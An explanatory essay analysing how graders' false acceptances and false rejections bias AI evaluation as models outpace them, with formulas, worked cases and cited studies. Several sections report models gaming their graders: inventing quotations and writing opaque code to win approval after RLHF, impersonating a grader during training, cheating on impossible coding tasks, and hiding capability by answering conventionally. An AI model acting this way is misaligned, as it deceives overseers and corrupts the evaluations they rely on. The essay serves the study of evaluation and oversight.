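# How grading bias shifts as AI models pull ahead of their graders

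## The claim that grading errors change direction as models improve

People test AI models by giving them tasks and counting how many they get right. Some tasks have an independent check, which settles whether the work is right regardless of anyone's opinion. A sum has a known answer, a chess game has a result on the board, and a working program or a machine-checked proof can also serve as a check. A diagnosis, a research plan or a proof in ordinary prose often has no such check at the time of marking, so the mark depends on a grader, which may be a person, another model or a fixed set of tests.

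Reliance on graders is likely to grow, because tests with answer keys eventually stop being useful. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, trace mathematics tests from grade-school arithmetic to research questions that take experts days. Each generation of tests cost more to write and was useful for less time. They foresee a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer reliably write hard questions, confirm the reference answers or assess whole solutions. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* proposes, as one replacement, entering models wherever people already judge each other's work, such as best-paper awards, law reviews and short-story contests. Those tests would be richer, and their results would depend more on human opinion.

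According to a two-part argument, such opinions go wrong in a predictable way that depends on the capability gap, which is how much better the model is than the grader at the task. While the model is near the grader's level, its mistakes are well written and hard to spot, so the grader passes flawed work and overrates the model. Once the model is far beyond that level, its correct work looks strange, so the grader fails or ignores it and underrates the model. If both parts are true, assessments of dangerous capabilities would go from too alarming to too reassuring just as the models became more dangerous.

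### One expert and ten answers

Suppose an expert grades ten answers from a model, and six are correct, so the model's true success rate is 60%. The expert passes five of the six correct answers, and also passes two of the four wrong ones because they are well written. The measured score is therefore 70%. The grading bias is the measured score minus the true success rate, which here is +10 percentage points. A positive bias means the expert overestimated the model.

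A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the grader passes. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers passed, here two out of four, or 50%. A false rejection is a correct answer that the grader fails, and its rate is the share of correct answers failed, here one out of six, or about 17%. False acceptances raise the measured score and false rejections lower it. The true success rate at which the two effects cancel is called the crossing point.

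False acceptances, where a grader passes work that should fail, need to be counted separately from false rejections, where it fails work that should pass. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares programs that grade AI work against a list of criteria. On one data set, two of these programs, Gandalf and Archipelago, showed no clear difference on F1, a common combined measure of accuracy, yet Archipelago made about 45 more false rejections per run. Using GPT-5.4 with Archipelago removed about 27 false acceptances per run but added about 238 false rejections. Someone who saw only the models' scores could have mistaken the effect of that grader change for a decline in the models.

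In that comparison, a human marker's opinion was used as the ground truth. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, also relies on human judgment. It lists a high false-accept rate and a high false-reject rate as separate faults of an automatic evaluator, and its proposed remedies for both include sending doubtful outputs to human evaluators. That works as long as the humans are the better judges, which they are not for very capable models if the two-part argument is right.

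A third outcome is no verdict, when the grader cannot tell whether the answer is correct. If the expert in the ten-answer example cannot follow two of the correct answers she had passed, her passes fall to five. If "cannot tell" counts as a failure, the measured score is 50% and the bias is minus ten points. If the two answers are excluded, the score is five out of eight, or 62.5%, and the bias is slightly positive. The sign of the bias therefore depends on how "cannot tell" is counted, even though the model's answers are the same.

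Scoring "cannot tell" as a failure lowers the measured score because the answer stays in the total but can never count as a pass. If the answer was correct, this is a false rejection. Dropping such answers also skews the score, because the ones the grader cannot follow are probably those furthest beyond her ability. The score then covers only the part of the model's work that she can judge.

Marro and colleagues chose different rules of this kind for different situations in their own benchmark. One model writes a mathematics question, another answers it, and the first model may then allege a specific fault in the answer. A panel of other models rules on the allegation, and human adjudicators step in when the panel disagrees. An answer wins if nobody shows a fault in it. It loses for "obscurity" if steps are missing or if a computation in it would take too long to check. If the humans cannot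 resolve the dispute, the benchmark drops the episode. The obscurity rule stops a model from winning by being unintelligible, but it also fails correct work that nobody involved can follow.

### Flawed work that reads well

One reason to expect false acceptance near the grader's level is that people judge answers partly by their presentation. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and fluent language could hide factual errors from them. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician describes chatbots answering technical questions with clearly argued proofs that tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the research frontier. Every model the writer tried assumed that a piece of theory about ordinary categories (a kind of abstract mathematical structure) carries over to a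 certain infinite-dimensional kind, which specialists know is false. Models have improved a great deal since, so the example is weak evidence about current ability, but a single false assumption inside an otherwise orderly argument is the kind of error a competent non-specialist would pass.

Training can make this worse even if the model has no intent to deceive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that training on human approval optimises work to look correct to its judges. The errors that survive are then concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper adds that a model's mistakes may not resemble human ones. For example, a model might build a test for covert scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the system being tested.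 A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

Graders have more chances to make these errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. An impossible task has no correct solution, so a grader who passes any submission has made a false acceptance.

### Correct work that looks wrong

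The clearest statement of the other half of the claim is David Manheim's essay *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. He writes that in 1970, grandmasters could have measured chess programs by grading their moves, and that this would have worked for decades. By the late 1990s it would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters choose are not always the ones that win. Chess never depended on such grades because programs can be ranked by playing each other, but medicine has no equivalent contest.

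Manheim's two medical cases differ in whether the patient's outcome can later reveal the grading error. In one, a model finds a cancer on a scan where no human can see it, and its score drops because a human labeled the scan cancer-free. The disease develops anyway, so a year later the patient's records could show that the model was right, though Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would check. In the other, a model recommends a treatment that doctors' guidelines advise against but that would work better than theirs. Doctors "would reject the 'bad' suggestions", so the patient never receives the treatment and no outcome contradicts the doctors.

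That makes false rejection the harder error to discover. If a grader accepts bad advice, somebody may act on it and may notice that it fails. Good advice that the grader rejects doesn't get tried, so there is no result to show that it was good.

These are thought experiments, and one of Manheim's own remarks limits them. When a chess engine recommends a move that a top grandmaster thinks is wrong, people no longer say that the engine is wrong. Graders who know that they are outclassed can defer. In chess they know it because thousands of games have shown it, so the argument is strongest in fields with no such record. Manheim also describes a different problem, in which people and models both get full marks on the hardest exams. Those marks are correct, but the exam understates the model's lead because its questions are too easy to show it.

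The claim depends on models producing correct work that experts cannot, which has already happened, at least in biology. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes problems built on real biological data, and the company's latest models solved many that a panel of human experts could not. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, at least one of up to five experts solved 76 of the tasks, and no expert solved another 23. The benchmark scores only the final answer, so the models lost no points for using unfamiliar methods. Experts grading the reasoning would have had to judge solutions to problems that none of them could solve.

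A lemma in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) concerns outputs that a grader cannot tell apart. Let P(x) be what the grader perceives of an output x, and let g be the rule that turns a perception into a verdict. If a correct output x and a wrong output y look the same to the grader, then P(x) = P(y), so g(P(x)) = g(P(y)) and both get the same verdict. Passing both falsely accepts y, and failing both falsely rejects x. The grader must therefore err or abstain, but the lemma does not determine the direction of the error.

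The direction depends on whether people accept or reject work they cannot follow, and the sources disagree on this. Manheim expects them to reject it. The mathematician in Scientific American similarly refuses to trust a language model's proof without being able to verify it personally. By contrast, Bowkis and colleagues warn that future safety research may rest on arguments that humans cannot follow, with errors that are impossible to identify, and that this work could still pass extensive human review. If they are right, there is no reason to expect false acceptance to become less common as the gap widens.

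A very capable model might also never give its grader a strange answer. Mahran proves that an examinee can answer as though it saw no more than its evaluator does, provided it can draw every distinction the evaluator draws and knows how the evaluator perceives. Training on the grader's marks would reward similar behavior, because a conventional answer that the grader likes would score higher than a better one that the grader would fail. False rejections would then stay rare, and nobody could tell from the measured score how far ahead of its grader the model was.

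### From a wrong mark to a wrong assessment

A grading error becomes a safety problem when someone uses the grade to judge how dangerous a model is. For example, if a reviewer passes a model's plan for making a biological weapon when the plan would not work, the result is a false alarm, because the model appears to have a dangerous capability it lacks. If the reviewer fails a plan that would work, the assessment misses a capability the model has and gives false reassurance.

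Grading errors have the opposite effect when the output is evidence of safety. If a model argues that code it has written is harmless, a reviewer can let dangerous code through by accepting a bad argument or raise a false alarm by rejecting a sound one.

| The graded output is evidence of | False acceptance leads to | False rejection leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, such as a plan for a weapon | False alarm | False reassurance |
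| Safety, such as a model's argument that its own code is harmless | False reassurance | False alarm |

So the predicted drift from false alarm to false reassurance applies only to evidence of danger. For evidence of safety, the same argument implies the reverse drift, with reviewers too easily satisfied at first and later rejecting sound arguments they cannot follow. The warning from Bowkis and colleagues belongs in the lower left cell of the table, and they expect that problem to get worse as models become more capable.

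Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows how much an assessment of danger can depend on expert ratings. Specialists in biology, chemistry and biosecurity worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. None has yet given any model a 4. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* system card agrees that the model probably can't replace the rare expertise that a novel weapon requires, but objects that the verdict relies on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry.

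The ratings alone cannot show whether the 4s are missing because the model lacks such insights or because the reviewers could not recognise one. The reviewers' other findings favour the simpler explanation, that the model lacks them. They caught scaling errors of an order of magnitude, and figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. One would expect this of a model near its graders' level. Anthropic concedes in the card that the scoring of one automatic test, on designing DNA that evades screening, may err in both directions, by excluding valid approaches and by passing designs that would not produce a functional virus.

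Testing the argument requires cases where an independent check later showed whether the grader or the model was right. The first question is whether graders pass fluent mistakes near their own level and also fail correct work far above it. If they do both, the second question is whether false rejections ever become more common than false acceptances.

A better model makes fewer mistakes for a grader to miss, so false acceptances can become rarer even if the grader gets no better at catching mistakes. Marro and colleagues found a hint of this in pairs of answers to the same question that had both survived criticism. When two such answers contradict each other, at least one is a false acceptance. Contradictions occurred in 14 to 18% of pairs involving the old model GPT-3.5 and in at most 0.4% of pairs between frontier models, although this count would miss cases where two strong models shared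 a mistake. We can only tell from the cases whether false rejections grow in the meantime or shrink as well.

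## How false acceptances and false rejections add up to one bias

Three quantities determine the grading bias: the true success rate p, the false acceptance rate A and the false rejection rate R. A share p of the model's outputs are correct, and the grader passes all of these except a fraction R. The other 1 − p are wrong, and the grader passes a fraction A of them. Adding the two groups gives the measured score m:

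m = p(1 − R) + (1 − p)A

Subtracting the true success rate leaves the bias:

bias = m − p = (1 − p)A − pR

For the expert with ten answers, p was 0.6, A was 0.5 and R was 1/6. The bias is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1, the same ten percentage points we found by counting.

A counts in proportion to the wrong answers and R in proportion to the correct ones. A weak model gives its grader many chances to accept an error and few to reject good work, and a strong model does the reverse. The two terms cancel at the crossing point:

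p* = A/(A + R)

The expert's crossing point is 75%. The bias also equals (A + R)(p* − p), so it falls in a straight line as the model improves, from +A for a model that gets nothing right to −R for a model that gets everything right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same line for language models that grade other models.

So a grader whose habits never change can still go from overestimating a model to underestimating it because the model improves on a fixed test, even if no one finds the model's work strange. This makes the two-part argument harder to test. A change in the sign of the bias is not enough to show that graders fail a larger share of correct work as models pull ahead, which would require R itself to rise.

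The crossing point can also be so high that the bias hardly ever changes sign. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against checklists of ten points. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, which puts its crossing point at about 99%. Zhu could tell whether the grader was too lenient or too harsh only because the correct verdicts were known in advance. A standard reliability statistic that doesn't require those verdicts was 0.52 for both this grader and perfect grading.

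### A worked case: questions about solar cells

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) uses 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Many ask for a quantity, such as the median of a group of devices or the number of papers that meet a condition. A program computed every correct answer from a database of 45,441 device records, which provides a firm independent check on the judges. Six question-answering systems, all using the open model Qwen3-14B but with different ways of looking things up, wrote 4,530 answers, of which only 20.4% were correct.

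One of the graders was Qwen3-14B itself, this time with the answer key. It rejected correct answers at a higher rate (16.6%) than it accepted wrong ones (10.3%), but wrong answers were about four times as common. False acceptances therefore added 8.2 points to the score, while false rejections removed 3.4. The reported score was 25.2%, compared with a true score of 20.4%.

This grader's crossing point is 10.3/(10.3 + 16.6), or 38%. If it kept the same two error rates with better systems, a true score of 60% would be measured as 54%, and a true score of 90% as 76%. A perfect system would score 83%. The measured score would rise by only 0.73 points for each point of real improvement, so anyone relying on it would also underestimate how fast the systems were improving.

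Other graders marked the same answers, some of them without the key. The crossing points below follow from their two error rates.

| Grader and what it saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Crossing point | Reported score (truth: 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, answer key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 38% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, answer key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 70% | 32.5% |
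| Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved material only | 8.9% | 33.2% | 21% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no help | 11.1% | 30.7% | 27% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, no help | 45.7% | 41.1% | 53% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, no help | 58.0% | 22.4% | 72% | 62.1% |

The fourth row shows that a grader can have a small bias and still grade badly. Given only the retrieved material, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected a third of the correct answers, yet the score it reported was almost exactly right because the true success rate happened to be close to its crossing point. With the same error rates, a system that was right 90% of the time would have scored 61%.

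### When the test gets harder along with the model

The bias shifts from overestimate to underestimate as p, the model's success rate on a particular test, rises. If the test stays the same, p rises as models improve. But the history traced by Marro and colleagues shows that people keep replacing tests once models come close to a perfect score. If each new test were hard enough to bring the best model back down to 20%, the error rates of Qwen3-14B in the worked case would produce an initial overestimate of about five points on every new test, however capable the model had become.

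Harder questions are probably also harder to grade, so the error rates would change too. If A and R both doubled, the crossing point would remain at 38%, because it depends only on their ratio, but the overestimate at a true 20% would double to about ten points. The bias would change sign at a low p only if R grew much faster than A.

Test writers can't always renew a test in this way. An assessment of whether a model can help make a particular weapon has to cover the steps needed to make it, and those stay the same as models improve. On such a test, p can keep rising past the crossing point.

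### Undoing the bias, and why old error rates mislead

If A and R are known, the true success rate can be recovered by solving the first formula for p:

p = (m − A)/(1 − A − R)

For the solar-cell grader this gives (0.252 − 0.103)/0.731, or 20.4% again. The correction comes from epidemiology. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and gave this correction.

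*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The rapid test wrongly flagged about 3% of uninfected people and missed about 6% of infected ones. Because most participants were uninfected, false positives outnumbered false negatives, just as false acceptances outnumber false rejections for a weak model. The corrected figure is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the study that measured the test's error rates included only 32 uninfected people.

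The correction can also produce impossible results. With the solar-cell grader's error rates, a measured score of 90% would give an estimated true success rate of 109%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such results may mean the error rates came from a group unlike the one under study.

The main danger in measuring A and R on last year's model and applying them to this year's is that the grader may treat the two models' answers differently. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the true success rate changes, provided that the grader treats all correct answers alike and all wrong answers alike, whichever model wrote them, but graders often don't meet this condition.

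In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to grade biology answers from two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and the slightly more accurate Gemma 3 12B. Mistral rejected about 1% of Qwen's correct answers and about 25% of Gemma's. Gemma's true success rate was 76.6%, but its measured score was 69.9%. Correcting that score with the error rates from Qwen's answers gave 24.4%, which increased the error from about 7 points to about 52.

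The leftover error has the same form as the original bias. Let A′ and R′ be the error rates on the old model and A and R those on the new one. The corrected figure then misses the truth by

[(1 − p)(A − A′) − p(R − R′)]/(1 − A′ − R′)

For a strong model, p is close to one, so a change in R affects the score far more than a change in A, and the division in the correction magnifies the effect. If the solar-cell grader's false rejection rate rose from 16.6% to 40% on a new system that was right 90% of the time, the measured score would be 55%, and correcting it with the old rates would raise it only to 61%. If graders do fail more of a stronger model's correct work, a correction that uses error rates from a weaker model will miss most of the effect.

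But error rates can also move the other way. A medical test's error rates depend on who takes it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) attributes this to people near the cut-off between sick and healthy, whom tests misclassify most. In one of the paper's simulations, the whole population becomes sicker, so more of the sick are clearly sick and more of the healthy are nearly sick. The test then misses a smaller share of the sick and wrongly flags a larger share of the healthy. By analogy, a better model's correct answers might be more plainly correct and its wrong answers closer to correct. R would then fall as the model improved and A would rise, the opposite of what the two-part argument predicts.

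The strongest system in the solar-cell study fits that pattern. It could query the database directly, and 52.6% of its answers were correct. Without the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers, compared with 6 to 11% of wrong answers from the systems that searched text. Claude gave the system a score of 66.4%, which implies that it rejected only about 16% of the correct answers, roughly half its average false rejection rate. Adjusting the score using Claude's average error rates from the table would raise it to 95%, even further from the true 52.6%.

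The remedy is to measure A and R on the new model's own answers, but this requires knowing which of those answers are correct. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of answers whose correctness an evaluator must know by more than half. An evaluator who would have needed 1,000 such answers without a grader still needs at least 500.

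### A grader that must solve the problem to grade it

A and R can also be derived from an assumption about how a grader works. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models a grader with no answer key. The grader works out its own solution and passes the model's answer if the two agree. The grader's competence, c, is the probability that its own solution is right.

A correct answer passes only if the grader also gets the problem right, so R = 1 − c. A wrong answer passes only if the grader has made the same mistake, so A is the chance of a shared mistake. If a question has k possible answers and the grader's mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones, then A = (1 − c)/(k − 1). The crossing point is then 1/k and doesn't depend on c. With four options that is 25%, the score expected from guessing, so this grader would underestimate every model that does better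 than chance. When answers are free text, two independent mistakes almost never match, so the crossing point is close to zero.

Real mistakes do not fall evenly, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. There is still a limit. The grader can agree with a wrong answer only when it is wrong itself, so A can be at most 1 − c, which is R. The crossing point A/(A + R) therefore can't exceed one half. For a model with p above one half and a grader with c below one:

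bias = (1 − p)A − p(1 − c) ≤ (1 − c)(1 − 2p) < 0

If a grader has a competence of 70% and a model is right 80% of the time, the grader underestimates the model by 18 points, even if it repeats the model's mistake every time both are wrong. Such a grader cannot overestimate a model that is right more than half the time, however often the two make the same mistake.

That result holds only if c is the same on the items the model gets right and those it gets wrong. It usually isn't, because problems that are hard for the model tend to be hard for the grader too, as Chen and colleagues note. Suppose the grader can solve 90% of the items the model gets right but only 40% of those it gets wrong. R is then 10% and A can be as high as 60%, so the crossing point can reach 86%.

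*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used 71 models' actual answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, treating one model's answers as the key and marking the others against it. Each grader overestimated models less accurate than itself and underestimated more accurate ones. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. The crossing point was therefore near the grader's own accuracy instead of at 25%.

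A simplified case shows how shared difficulty pushes the crossing point up. Suppose the grader solves 80% of the questions, and a better model solves all of those and some harder ones. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The grader would overestimate the model until the model's success rate reached 87.5%. At that point, 7.5% of all answers would be false rejections, on questions that only the model solved, and another 7.5% would be false acceptances.

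The arithmetic comes closest to the two-part argument here, because the sign of the bias depends on whether the model is better than its grader. But these graders marked the answers without reading them. A grader that reads them may recognise a good solution it could not have found, or be persuaded to accept a bad one.

Chen and colleagues limit their model to problems with a single correct answer, which the grader judges without a list of criteria or outside evidence. Their main exception is work that is easier to check than to produce. Someone who cannot factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors to check them. Sometimes checking the units, or one step of a proof, is enough to expose an error. In such cases R can be well below 1 − c, and a grader far weaker than the model can still grade it fairly. Chen and colleagues also expect that reading a candidate's reasoning can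 help the grader solve the problem, so the grader's competence while grading may be higher than its score when working alone.

The paper's experiments mostly test a related prediction, that a grader which cannot solve problems better than chance cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. On research mathematics questions with five options, Claude Sonnet solved 27% by itself, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, and its grades were no better than chance. On factual questions it solved 57%, and its grades did help separate right answers from wrong ones. In one of five comparisons, a grader did better than the theoretical model allows, which the paper attributes to imperfect measurements.

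In a small trial, graders chose which changes to keep in another model's written instructions. The grader that had been shown to distinguish right answers from wrong ones accepted no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the helpful ones. The theory predicts this imbalance for free-text answers, although the result comes from only three runs.

The database system in the solar-cell study breaks the one-half limit, since Claude Opus 5.5 overestimated its success rate by 14 points when the true rate was 52.6%. Without the answer key, Claude could not recompute a median from hundreds of papers, so it is very unlikely to have graded by solving the questions itself. It most likely relied on how credible the answers looked.

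### Rejecting, deferring or giving no verdict

A grader who can neither solve a problem nor check the solution can reject the answer, defer to the model and pass it, or give no verdict.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 answers, 90 are correct. The grader can follow 60 of the 100 and marks these perfectly, passing the 57 that are correct. She cannot follow the other 40, of which 33 are correct.

| What she does with the 40 answers | Measured score | Bias |
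|---|---|---|
| Rejects them | 57% | −33 points |
| Defers to the model | 97% | +7 points |
| Gives no verdict, and the evaluator counts these as failures | 57% | −33 points |
| Gives no verdict, and the evaluator drops these answers | 95% | +5 points |

Deferring makes a strong model's score only slightly less accurate, because most of the answers the grader accepts this way are correct. It would distort a weak model's score far more. If only 10 of the 40 answers were correct, deferring would add 30 points and rejecting would remove 10. Deferring also doesn't help find the remaining errors, however good the score looks.

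Most graders would presumably make both false acceptances and false rejections. Suppose a grader passes a fraction d of the answers she can't follow, and that correct answers are as common among these as among the rest. Her crossing point is then d, however many answers she can follow. If she passes 70% of the answers she can't follow, she overestimates models that are right less than 70% of the time and underestimates those that are right more often. To avoid underestimating a model that is right 95% of the time, she would have to pass at least 95% of the answers she can't follow. Ordinary caution is enough to keep her below that rate, which is a good reason to expect false rejections to dominate as models improve.

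A grader who always defers is the exception. With A = 1 and R = 0, the measured score is always 100%, so the bias is 1 − p and she overestimates every model that is less than perfect. The correction can't be computed because its denominator, 1 − A − R, is zero.

Something close to this happens in practice. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle transactions, the grading model found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the correction could not recover any of them. Among the six solar-cell systems, the one that answered from memory was right only 4.2% of the time. Grading without the answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers and ranked it first.

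Chen and colleagues' measurement of Claude Sonnet's own competence on a set of graduate-level science questions also depended heavily on whether unresolved answers were counted or dropped. On some questions, Sonnet reached its output limit before giving an answer. Its measured competence was 62.6% with these counted as failures and 84.0% with them left out, because the questions it failed to finish were mostly ones it could not solve.

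## People with minutes to judge a model trained to win their approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most often used to support the first half of the argument, that graders pass flawed work. The researchers measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common kind of training. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly.

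Both of the experiment's tasks had an independent check on whether the model's answers were correct. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already settled which answer was right. In APPS, a programming benchmark, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

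The graders were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which was typically several thousand words long. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Graders earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer. An "unsure" verdict counted as not approving, so it lowered the measured score.

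| Task and training reward | False acceptance rate, before and after | All grading errors, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, predicted verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| QuALITY, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| APPS, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

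False acceptance rose by up to 24.1 points on QuALITY and by 18.3 on APPS, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. In the first row of the table, the graders did worse than chance after the model was trained.

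The table also allows a rough estimate of false rejections, assuming the true success rate stayed the same. Each extra false acceptance raises both approval and the total error rate, while each extra false rejection lowers approval and raises the error rate. On APPS, approval and errors rose by the same amount, so practically all the new errors were false acceptances. In the first row, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0, so training for approval added about 11 points of false acceptances and 5 of false rejections.

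### What the approved wrong answers looked like

One QuALITY question asked what redirecting funds would do for open-access journals, which are free to read. The untrained model wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds, and supported this with loose, general reasoning. The trained model gave the same answer but supported it with invented quotations from the passage, which named economists and described billions of dollars in yearly benefits to national economies. Even if the quotations had been real, a benefit to the American economy would not show that publishers would gain funds. The grader accepted the answer, explaining that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

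The untrained model invented evidence too, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of the model's arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and had smaller logical gaps.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so graders gave up on reading them and relied on a few tests. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, but its clear layout let graders see that it had missed a condition, and they rejected it. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but graders couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests and approved it when it passed them all.

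### More able, or selected for approval

A model's errors can become harder to spot for two reasons. A more able model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the rest are subtler, even without training for graders' approval. Such training can also make errors harder to spot, because it reinforces whatever graders approved before, and they approve a wrong answer only if they miss the error. Wen and colleagues compared two versions of one model that were right about equally often, so greater ability can't explain their result.

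When they trained the model on true correctness instead of approval, false acceptance rose far less. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, this training rewarded only the right choice, not the case made for it, so the model's arguments stayed unconvincing and graders tended to answer "unsure". The second half of the argument predicts that graders will fail to credit better answers from models far beyond them, but here this happened with a small model that was bad at explaining its answers.

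Whether false acceptances become less common as models pull ahead depends partly on why they happen. If graders are fooled only because the model is near their level, the problem might pass once its work becomes too strange to be convincing. But selection for approval continues for as long as developers train on graders' verdicts, and a more capable model presumably has more ways to win approval. This selection therefore gives no reason to expect the false acceptance rate to fall as the gap grows.

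The bias can still shrink as wrong answers become rarer. If graders pass 70% of wrong answers, a model that is right 95% of the time gains only 3.5 points. If they also failed 30% of its correct answers, it would lose 28.5 points, and they would underrate it by 25 points overall. But training for approval should also reduce false rejections. If graders rejected only 2% of its correct answers, they would still overrate the model by 1.6 points.

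### Was the training realistic?

The experiment used two small models that are now old, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with seven billion parameters. The training signal also didn't come from the study's graders. For the programs, Wen and colleagues noticed that people each wrote roughly two simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official ones. That reward was a decent substitute for human verdicts, correlating with them almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.59 against 0.63). The rewards for the reading task were much worse substitutes.

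In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was real. The model in training received only the opening of each story. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of these shortened stories no longer contained enough to determine the answer, so the model could usually raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess.

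They then repeated the training with the general reward. With the original set-up, the reward again rose and correctness did not. With full stories, a newer Llama model and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer, correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, correctness stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

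Wen and colleagues responded that limiting the reward model's information was deliberate, because real graders work with limited information too. This is partly convincing, since a person with three minutes can't read the whole story, and a reward model without access to it crudely approximates that person. The defence is weaker for the model in training, since developers would normally want it to have the material it is answering questions about.

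The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this much misleading work, but not the finding that people approved far more of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often graders would have approved the 28% of answers that their better-trained model got wrong. They consider the underlying risk plausible. The programming result is also more reliable than the reading result because most of the problem descriptions were intact, although about a third were cut short and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

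The time limit is the other obvious weakness. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or the graders' skill, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect would disappear if experts had an afternoon to grade. An expert with that much time could have read the story and noticed that the quotations weren't in it. The result applies best to quick ratings by people with no particular stake in the answer, and a lot of the feedback used in training is like this.

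Quick judgments of newer models are still unreliable. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini models to questions about digital circuits. No model matched the official solution on seven of the questions, but students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgments on those questions. The study was small and had no before-and-after comparison, so it can't separate the effects of training from those of ability.

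### A model that overtakes its grader during training

A newer experiment at Google DeepMind avoids most of these problems by using mathematics questions with known answers, although its grader is a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to win the approval of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The grader could solve about 66% of the questions. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it, reaching about 73% on questions held back from training. After that, its accuracy fell while the grader's approval kept rising.

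The bias grew after the model overtook its grader. The model learned to insert text that impersonated the grader, and about 90% of its answers contained such text by 30% of the way through training. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and claimed that problems were flawed. Meanwhile, the grader's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

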